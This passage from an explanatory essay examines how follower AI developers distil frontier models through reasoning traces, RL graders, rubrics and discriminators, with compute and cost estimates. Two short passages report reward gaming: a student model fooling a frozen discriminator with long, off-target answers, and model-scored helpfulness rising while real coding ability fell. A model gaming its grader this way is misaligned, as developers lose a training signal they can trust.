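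Guha and colleagues provide a more direct measure of how much written steps help. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B has a setting that turns its reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Turning reasoning off lowered its score from 45.3% to 2.0% on AIME 2025 and from 89.0% to 48.8% on MATH500. Its score on one programming test barely changed, falling from 68.4% to 67.1%. A student model that never writes out steps can therefore fail at problems well within its ability, though this doesn't prove that writing steps is enough, because the steps also have to be good.

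The GSM8K jump is therefore weak evidence about how much selling access to a leading model helps rivals catch up. If training on a free 7B model's outputs works equally well, rivals can gain the same skill without the leading model.

MATH better shows how much traces help a student that already has some grasp of the answer format. On that test, traces beat question-and-answer pairs by 0.8 points when they came from Gemini, 3.6 from GPT and 5.1 from Claude. These gains may be small partly because of the set-up. Allouah and colleagues trained on about 5,000 problems and limited each training example to 2,048 tokens, whereas Guha and colleagues used 1.2 million examples and let their models write up to 32,768 tokens in tests. A 3B student trained on short traces probably can't learn much about solving competition problems. The large gains of the 7B and 32B students on AIME suggest that traces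 can help far more when the student is stronger and there is more data, although those experiments lacked an answer-only comparison.

Allouah and colleagues also compared formats for the commercial models' output. Students learned most from full reasoning traces. They learned less from summaries of the reasoning but still recovered substantial ability, and bare answers were generally the least useful. So Lambert's warning about data without reasoning seems too strong if it extends to summaries. A summary of Jack's problem could drop every false start and still keep the three calculations, which are nearly all a student needs. If the hard part of a problem is finding an approach, a summary would presumably leave out more of what matters.

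The same paper tests whether a student gains by concentrating on the most useful traces. During training, each example received a weight

w ∝ exp(η × v)

where v estimates how far a training step on that example would also reduce the student's errors on separate practice problems, and η sets how strongly the student favours high values. With ordinary traces from the 7B teacher, the weighting made almost no difference: about 57% either way on GSM8K, and 15.3% against 15.2% on MATH. It helped a great deal only when the teacher's developer had deliberately made the traces harder to learn from. Together with the OpenThoughts results on wrong answers, this suggests that a follower with good questions and a normal teacher gains little from picking over the responses.

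### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Lambert says that in practice a follower's best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody would have guessed, rather than the most capable one it can get. OpenThoughts and Ai2's Olmo models, the leading projects that publish their whole training recipe, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers.

In the OpenThoughts experiments, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 beat it by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. Students trained on QwQ's maths traces averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for those trained on R1's. With programming traces, QwQ's students averaged 44.2 and R1's 42.3. Guha and colleagues switched to QwQ for their final dataset. Students of the third candidate, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged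 only about 30, so the choice of teacher can matter a great deal.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, offer an explanation based on how improbable the teacher's text is to the student. They measure this with perplexity, which is e raised to the student's average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the student would have written exactly this text, and a perplexity of 8 means that it was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among eight tokens. Their "perplexity premium" is the student's average loss on the teacher's text y* minus its average loss on its own text y:

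premium = −(1/n*) Σ ln Q(y*ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ ln Q(yᵢ)

where each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and n* and n are the lengths of the two texts.

A high premium matters because fine-tuning makes larger corrections on words the student considered less probable. As in the medicine example, the correction is 0.10 for a word the student gave a 90% probability and 0.98 for a word it gave 2%. An unusual turn of phrase therefore gets nearly ten times the correction of a familiar one, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

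Ishmam and Marino studied small models that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering products from a shop. A student model first learned from demonstrations and then tried the tasks itself. For each failure, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake and rewrote the student's reasoning and actions from that point on. The rewritten text had several times the perplexity of the student's own. Most of the excess was in the reasoning, while the corrected actions, such as button clicks, were much less surprising. As a result, the actions that repaired the failure accounted for only a few percent of the training loss.

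They then gave GPT-5.5 samples of the student's writing and had it make its corrections in that style. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter student performed after training on different kinds of corrections:

| Corrections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| By GPT-5.5, in the student's style | 41.1% |
| By GPT-5.5, in its own style | 33.0% |
| By GPT-5.5, reworded afterwards by the student | 25.9% |
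| By the student alone | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over and finishes the task | 17.5% |

Matching the student's style raised the score by 8 points with the same teacher, failures and training method. Each of the top two scores has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the difference is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The lower rows show that familiar wording isn't enough, and the best training text also contains something new to the student. A student that corrects itself writes in its own style but learns little from the result, and one that rewords GPT-5.5's corrections can spoil the reasoning.

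The teacher's ability still matters, though. When Ishmam and Marino replaced GPT-5.5 with other teachers, the student completed 33.3% of tasks with corrections from Claude Opus 5 and 26.9% with corrections from Qwen-3.8 27B. Qwen-3.8 27B was the weakest teacher even though the student was also a Qwen model, and they attribute its result to its lower ability. That explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 5, which is a frontier model. The student had earlier been trained on GPT-5.5's demonstrations, which may have made GPT-5.5 easier to learn from.

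Style is a plausible explanation for the OpenThoughts result as well. QwQ and the OpenThoughts student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's traces may have been closer to the student's own style than R1's were. But this doesn't show that a weaker teacher is generally better. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the follow-up to s1 replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME to Gemini's 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the new student as better than the old one.

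A leader that blocks access to its own model may therefore not deprive a follower of the best available teacher. QwQ and R1 are open-weight models with visible reasoning, so anyone can collect traces from them without an account at OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert expects a leader's model to be most valuable in subjects where the leader is far ahead. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers have a large advantage. A follower entering that field could use a frontier model's responses for its first round of fine-tuning, but it would still need a long process of filtering, further data generation and RL.

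## Using the stronger model as a grader and task writer in reinforcement learning

A student model trained on answers or reasoning traces learns to copy text that a teacher model has already written. A follower can also train its model by reinforcement learning (RL), on the model's own attempts. The follower has to run this training itself, but a rival's stronger model can help by writing the tasks and grading the attempts.

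### How a model learns from its own attempts

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem.
2. A simple program scores each attempt. In maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases.
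3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It changes the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

where r is the attempt's own score. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the problem about Jack's driving reach 999,000 miles and score 1, while the other 12 give 333,000 or some other wrong number and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely, including the line that converts months into years. Nobody has to tell the model which line mattered, because over many problems the useful lines turn up more often in successful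 attempts.

If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Why the attempts must be the student's own

Buying the attempts from a rival would not work well. A leading model would probably solve Jack's problem 16 times out of 16, and identical scores give the student nothing to learn from. On harder problems the scores would differ, but the mistakes would be the teacher's, and the student's may be quite different. The training rule also divides each token's current probability by its probability under the version of the model that wrote it, to keep one batch from changing the model too much. The follower doesn't know the second probability for text from a closed model. It can still fine-tune on the teacher's correct solutions, but that would be copying rather than reinforcement learning.

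Attempts also go out of date, because every update changes the model that generated them. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, used them for 16 updates, and then generated new ones. The full run took 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million attempts, and used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours.

### First successes and new problems

Guo and colleagues conclude that RL needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough computing power. A rival's model can help with the questions and the checking, but it can't provide the computing power. It can also help a student model that is too weak to get started.

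If a student solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. At p = 0.1% that chance is 1.6%, so almost every problem produces no success for the student to learn from. At 1% it is 15%, and at 20% it is 97%. Fine-tuning the student on a few thousand of a teacher's traces, which developers call cold-start data, can raise p before RL begins.

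New problems are useful for RL only if their answers can be checked. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest websites that do not publish their test cases, so it had its own older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases. It discarded tests that gave wrong results for solutions known to be correct, and kept tests that caught solutions known to be wrong. A follower could give the same work to a rival's model. This would take far fewer requests than having that model grade each attempt, because tests written once can score any number of attempts.

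DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. Proofs, essays and advice need a grader that can evaluate written answers, and a stronger model is an obvious candidate. But the model being trained can learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. When DeepSeek used a model to score R1's helpfulness, longer training raised the scores while performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

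### Training a critic to recognise the teacher's answers

A text-only API can support feedback on the student's own writing even if the teacher never reads it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts and trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell them from the student's. Their method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD):

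1. As a warm-up, they fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. The student writes several new answers to each prompt, and RL adjusts it towards those that the discriminator scores highest.
3. The discriminator trains on the new answers, so that it can again tell the two models apart.
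4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the student stops improving.

The discriminator's loss on a pair of answers is

−ln σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where D is the score. If the teacher's answer leads by 2 points the loss is 0.13, and if the scores are equal it is 0.69. Step 3 turned out to be essential. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student took only about 300 steps to find a way of fooling it, by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that departed a long way from the teacher's.

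GAD training raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, with GPT-4o as judge. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers raised it to 50.6, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. Ye and colleagues call the student comparable to its teacher. But a 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 before any of this training, so the test does little to separate models of very different ability. Human annotators also preferred the GAD students, but in 2023 crowd workers had also liked models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

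Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a flaw in the discriminator's training. It learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, but RL requires it to tell the student's better answers from its worse ones. If the teacher's answer scores 2, two student answers scoring −1 and +1 give an average loss of 0.18, while two scoring 0 give 0.13. The loss is therefore lower when the discriminator gives the student's answers the same score. In about 8.5% of the groups of answers from one GAD run, the scores varied by less than 15% of the overall spread, which leaves mostly noise to learn from. Penalising closely bunched scores cut that share to below 2%.

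Chen and colleagues do without a discriminator in SODA, their method of pairing each teacher answer with one that the student wrote before training. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, they train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

−ln σ( β × [ ln( Q(y⁺)/Q₀(y⁺) ) − ln( Q(y⁻)/Q₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer and y⁻ is the student's old, rejected answer. Q is the student's current probability of writing the answer, Q₀ is its probability just after the warm-up, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The rejected answers come from the student because there is little point in discouraging bad text it would never have written.

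Training with SODA took a tenth of the time that GAD needs and used 27% less peak memory. But SODA assumes that the student's answer is nearly always worse than the teacher's, which is safe when a 3B model learns from GPT-5 but a poor assumption when the follower's model is only slightly behind the leader's.

### Having the teacher grade against a rubric

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected four answers to each maths problem from the teacher, GPT-5.2, and eight attempts from the student, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.2 compared the two sets and wrote a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then marked every attempt as passing or failing each criterion, without access to its own four answers. The reward for RL was the weighted share of criteria that an attempt passed.

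One of their examples asks for a number n such that n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. No such n exists. The first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and 2024 can't divide it. One attempt factorised the expression but missed the general argument, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337:

| Criterion | Weight | Partly correct attempt | Invented derivation |
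|---|---|---|---|
| States a final answer | 5 | pass | pass |
| Notices that an odd number can't be divisible by 2024 | 5 | fail | fail |
| Factorises correctly | 4 | pass | fail |
| Each step follows from the last | 5 | pass | fail |
| No invented or guessed numbers | 3 | pass | fail |
| Reward | 22 | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

The two attempts scored much closer together under a single overall mark, at 0.70 and 0.55. The rubric is still lenient, since an attempt that missed the one observation that settles the problem scores 0.77.

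The next table gives the percentage of problems the student solved after each kind of training. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. For GPQA Diamond, the group trained the student on science questions instead of maths.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
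| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 36.0 |
| Teacher scores each attempt in words (OVD) | 61.6 | 55.7 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| Teacher gives one overall mark | 62.5 | 56.6 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| Teacher grades against a rubric | 65.0 | 58.8 | 31.7 | 41.7 | 36.5 |

On AIME 2024, the rubric method beat GAD by 37.5 points. The rubric itself accounts for little of that gap, because using a plain overall mark from GPT-5.2 came within 2.5 points of the rubric method, less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The three methods in which GPT-5.2 reads the student's attempts all scored far above GAD, in which it never does. GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, so it probably can't recognise a correct solution much better than the student can, and differences in tone and layout are easier for it to detect. In science, no method gained even one point.

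Hong and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.2 saw when it wrote the rubric. The student scored 60.8 on AIME 2024 when GPT-5.2 saw only the problem, 62.3 when it also saw the student's attempts, and 61.4 when it saw the teacher's answers instead of the attempts. The score fell to 47.1 when GPT-5.2 saw the attempts and a single teacher answer. The researchers' explanation is that criteria drawn from one solution penalise students who find another valid route.

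Another of their experiments suggests that a follower may not lose a great deal by lacking the teacher's probabilities. They used an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so that they could compare training on its text with training on its probabilities. The same 4B student averaged 17.3 on the four maths tests after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 32.8 when the teacher's probabilities scored each token of the student's own attempts, and 45.9 with a rubric. A correct attempt got a higher rubric score than a wrong one about 90% of the time, but a higher probability from the teacher only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A teacher's probabilities partly measure whether the student writes as the teacher would, so a correct solution in an unfamiliar style can get a low probability.

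### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

Hong and colleagues did not include a student trained by RL with an ordinary answer checker, so their comparison doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 added beyond what practice alone would have achieved. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a student and also tests a method in which the teacher writes criticism.

In Zhu and colleagues' method, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong using the known answers. For a wrong attempt, Gemini 3.6 Flash locates the error and writes a hint that leaves out the final answer. The software calculates the student's probabilities for its own attempt with and without the hint. Where the hint makes the faulty words less likely, training lowers their probability more than that of the rest of the attempt. The student always trains on its own text and is tested without hints. The researchers also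 revise the instructions for writing hints during training, keeping a revision only if it helps the current student correct more errors.

| Training of Qwen3 students | Maths: 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Code: 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 8.0 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 34.0 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| RL with a checker, no teacher | 15.8 | 35.7 | 32.8 | 36.3 | 46.0 | 51.9 |
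| RL with a rubric | 22.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 | 34.6 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| RL with a checker and written criticism | 25.0 | 40.4 | 46.9 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 53.3 |

In maths, plain RL, without a teacher, gained the 4B student 19.2 points, compared with 21.6 for the rubric method. For the 1.7B and 8B students, plain RL produced a little over half of the rubric method's gain. The 8B result may overstate the teacher's contribution, because the 8B student oddly did worse than the 4B student under plain RL, and that run may have gone badly. In programming, the rubric method did worse than plain RL at every size. Test cases already check programs reliably, so replacing them with a model's opinion seems to throw information away.

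Written criticism helped more consistently. In the 1.7B student's maths run, it used 187 million Gemini tokens and raised the score to 25.0, from 16.5 for the same training without criticism.

The students in these experiments have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning, and both rubric experiments turned long reasoning off. The low starting scores therefore understate what the students could do, and some of the improvement probably comes from the students reasoning at length again. A follower near the frontier would start from a model that already reasons at length, and could expect a smaller improvement.

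### Whether distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows

Lambert was responding to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now takes place during RL and is becoming more important. Lambert thinks it is becoming less important. He thinks the teacher's text mainly gives a model its initial behaviour in supervised fine-tuning, a stage that contributed more of the model's final performance before developers scaled up RL. He doubts that the strongest models are very useful as graders, because grading during RL is messy and a follower couldn't afford to use a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable for it. He accepts Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and others used Claude in something resembling RL, but thinks there were too few samples to have a substantial effect.

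The scale of R1-Zero's training supports his point about cost. If its 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of R1's fine-tuning examples, a grader would have had to process about 27 billion tokens, more than 140 times what Zhu and colleagues used. But a follower would not need to send everything to the teacher, since a program can check most maths and code. DeepSeek also used its own V3 model to judge some answers against a known solution, which is much easier than solving the problem.

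R1-Zero is the best test of whether a model needs fine-tuning on reasoning traces before RL. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its V3 base model, without that step, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model came to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some knowledge indirectly, though they say they did not add such text deliberately. As a check, they ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. This makes it unlikely that the method depends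 on leaked traces from reasoning models. The result doesn't rule out help from older chatbots, whose step-by-step answers were already widespread online. The gain was also far smaller than R1-Zero's.

For R1, DeepSeek did use cold-start data made from R1-Zero's output. It kept correct, readable solutions and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. A model fine-tuned on these few thousand examples scored 59.0% on AIME, below R1-Zero, but followed instructions much better. RL then raised its score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. So the cold-start data mostly changed how the model wrote, while its skill came from RL, much as Lambert describes.

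Seeding may still have saved a lot of computing. Excluding pretraining of the base model, R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, while R1 took 41,000, plus 5,000 to create its fine-tuning data, and scored slightly better on AIME. The comparison is rough, since R1 also benefited from whatever DeepSeek had learned from the earlier run. DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero first to get its seeds, but a follower could buy similar ones from a rival.

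A more serious objection to Lambert's argument is that a leader's traces contain the results of its RL. The leader's model has found out by trial and error which ways of working succeed, and a student that copies them can skip the search. DeepSeek tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, giving one copy more than 10,000 steps of RL and fine-tuning another on 800,000 examples produced for R1:

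| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, RL alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, R1's examples alone | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Copying did clearly better on all three tests. In earlier trials, DeepSeek had found that a 7B model and a 16B model gained almost nothing on AIME from RL alone, because their longer attempts became repetitive. If traces transfer the results of RL this well, a leader that spends more on RL also makes the text it sells more useful to rivals who train on it, and the benefit of distillation need not shrink as fine-tuning's share of training does.

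However, the student that copied R1 scored below it on every test, and Guo and colleagues think further progress would still require stronger base models and more RL. They also expect that RL after distillation would have improved their students substantially. The value of a rival's traces therefore depends heavily on the follower's own base model. DeepSeek could do without such traces at 671 billion parameters, with some extra computing, but its 32B model scored more than 25 points lower on AIME when trained without them.

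## How much capability transfers and how much compute it saves

DeepSeek fine-tuned base models of very different sizes on the same 800,000 examples, so its results show how much of a teacher's ability students of each size can acquire. It used its own 671-billion-parameter V3 base, in an intermediate step towards R1, and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The scores in the table come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Only R1 had further reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning.

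| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, 671B | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 671B model came within two points of R1 on all three tests, but it had an advantage over any rival's student because most of the examples came from a model built on the same base. The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH, 47% on GPQA and 36% on AIME. The GPQA figure overstates how much capability transferred, since the questions have four options and guessing alone would score about 25%.

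### Why the scores fall at different rates

AIME problems usually take longer to solve than MATH problems, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. Suppose that a MATH problem takes 5 steps and an AIME problem 30. (These numbers are invented.) A modest fall in reliability per step then produces roughly the pattern in DeepSeek's results:

| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 30 steps right | Actual MATH and AIME scores |
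|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 97% | 81% | R1: 97.3 and 79.8 |
| 98% | 90% | 55% | 7B student: 92.8 and 55.5 |
| 96% | 82% | 29% | 1.5B student: 83.9 and 28.9 |

If small students fail mostly through occasional slips, taking the most common answer from many attempts should help, because the slips will differ while the correct answer recurs. DeepSeek also scored its students this way, using 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The 7B student's score rose from 55.5 to 83.3, level with the 32B student by the same measure, and the 1.5B student's rose from 28.9 to 52.7. The 7B student had evidently learned to solve most of the problems, but not reliably.

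GPQA depends more on knowing science. A small model can store fewer facts, and reasoning for longer will not supply a fact it never learned. DeepSeek's examples did little to fill such gaps. About 395,000 were in maths and 211,000 in programming, but only 10,000 were in science and engineering.

The students differ in their starting models as well as in size. DeepSeek trained the 1.5B and 7B students from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in maths, and the two larger ones from the general versions. The table therefore probably understates how quickly mathematical ability falls as the students get smaller. The different starting models may also account for some of the ten-point drop on GPQA between the 14B and 7B students.

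### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considered whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute could make up the difference. By its figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A technique narrows the gap between a leading AI developer and a follower only if it helps the follower more. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better algorithms does this, because leaders also have excellent researchers and have more compute for experiments. Leaders and followers can both copy other developers' methods. Training on a stronger model's outputs favors followers more, because the leader has no stronger model whose outputs it can buy.

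One way to measure the compute that distillation saves is to compare the student's pretraining compute with the amount an ordinary model needs to reach the same score. For the R1 students, Epoch AI estimates the saving at several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. DeepSeek's figures for GPT-4o, a leading 2024 model that answers without long reasoning, illustrate this difference between the tests. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on MATH, well below the 1.5B student, but 49.9 on GPQA, slightly above the 7B student.

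Extra compute in use offsets part of this saving in training. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in total. R1's students learned from traces of similar length, so a small student may need many times as many tokens to match a much larger model.

Epoch AI distrusts an estimate that varies so much from test to test, so it also looked for models that kept about 95% of another model's performance across many subjects. It found two rough examples. The first is OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The second is Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained partly on other models' outputs.

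Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for a narrow range by much more. It doubts that the broad saving reaches ten-fold. If "several" means three to five, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 30% to 50%.

That conclusion comes with four caveats:

- Distillation works less well as the student shrinks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability.
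- Developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their general ability.
- A leader can keep its strongest models to itself or sell them only to selected customers.
- A follower probably still needs to build its own RL tasks and run the training.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the R1 students on text alone, not on the teacher's token probabilities as Epoch AI describes, so they are better evidence about a rival with only an API than Epoch AI supposed. A more serious problem is that these savings apply to training a single finished model, while AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A three-fold saving on the final run could therefore leave most of a ten-fold gap in total compute in place.

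### What Olmo 3 saved

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. Since the two models are about the same size, this means training took roughly one-sixth as much computation. Epoch AI treats the six-fold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because better selection of web text and other improvements to the training recipe also helped.

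Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on several tests, a stronger claim than Ai2 itself makes. An updated version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 on 7 of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues list and trailed on the other 9. It led in following precise instructions (68.1 against 37.3 on one test) and on AIME 2025 (78.1 against 70.9), but trailed on GPQA (57.5 against 67.3) and in programming contests (83.3 against 90.2).

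The token count also leaves out the computing that produced the synthetic data. Training and evaluating the first 32B reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Lambert, who worked on the project, writes in Interconnects that the team generated synthetic data using millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits. The machines are not directly comparable, but the data may well have taken as much computing as the training. A follower that buys its text from a leader pays for this work in API fees and does not need the hardware.

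### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the trade-off more systematically, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They distilled models during pretraining, on web text, and measured each student's loss per token on new text. They found that they could predict a student's loss to within about 1% from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the amount of data:

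L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. The other capital and Greek letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term is the student's shortfall, the part of the teacher's ability that it fails to reproduce. It shrinks as the student grows or sees more data. The factor g makes the shortfall depend on how far the teacher is ahead:

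g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

where L̃ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on D tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are further constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises, because a small student finds a much better model harder to imitate. Some invented numbers show the effect for one student:

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
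|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| Medium | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Strong | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

A teacher of medium strength produces the best student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. A larger student, or one with more data, can make use of a stronger teacher. In these experiments the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss but different sizes would produce equally good students.

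Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues count three costs: training the student, running the teacher to produce the training targets, and training the teacher in the first place. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about 2. Suppose that a 10-billion-parameter student learns from 200 billion tokens, and that its teacher has 100 billion parameters and was itself trained on 2 trillion tokens:

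| Cost | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 100 billion × 200 billion | 4 × 10²² |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Training the teacher accounts for 96% of the total. A developer that has no teacher and needs only one student would do better to pretrain the student in the ordinary way. If a teacher already exists, distillation works better than ordinary pretraining, but only up to a certain amount of data or compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary pretraining does as well. A follower is in the more favourable second situation, because the leader has already trained the teacher and charges only for its use.

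The fitted constants are of little use for estimating how much compute a follower would save by training on a model's API outputs. In these experiments, the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token, on up to 512 billion tokens, and even the largest models were tiny by current standards. A lower loss on web text also doesn't translate directly into a score on AIME.

### What the text costs

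R1's 804,745 fine-tuning examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. The table shows what such quantities would cost at an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens:

| Amount of text | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to distil R1 | 4 billion | $80,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of what MiniMax may have obtained from Claude | 100 billion | $2 million |
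| The top of Lambert's range for MiniMax and Moonshot AI together | 400 billion | $8 million |

The last two amounts are based on guesses about how long an exchange is. An exchange also includes the customer's own text, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate.

The fine-tuning itself takes little compute. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a 32B student for two or three passes over R1's examples takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ in total, about 2,000 times as much.

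Neither figure includes the student's base model. A follower can download an open-weight model for free, but is then limited to what other developers have chosen to release. Pretraining its own model would cost much more than the text. At $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages that extend it took 47 of the 56 days and accounted for about $2.3 million of that. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million by a similar calculation.

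The follower must also find good questions and pay for responses that it later throws away. DeepSeek generated several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. If a follower did the same and kept one in four, its cost would rise from $80,000 to $320,000. Lambert notes that adding a teacher's outputs to a training recipe is a research problem, since they sometimes make the student worse for no obvious reason. Testing different mixtures takes researchers and compute, which the token price doesn't include.

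RL adds to the cost, though R1's was surprisingly cheap. Again at $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 together cost $294,000, excluding the earlier experiments and the V3 base model. The fine-tuning data made up only $10,000 of that, an eighth of what the same text would cost at the assumed API price. Buying traces instead of training R1-Zero would have saved perhaps $200,000. Skipping the search for a training recipe that works saves more, but nobody has published a figure for that.

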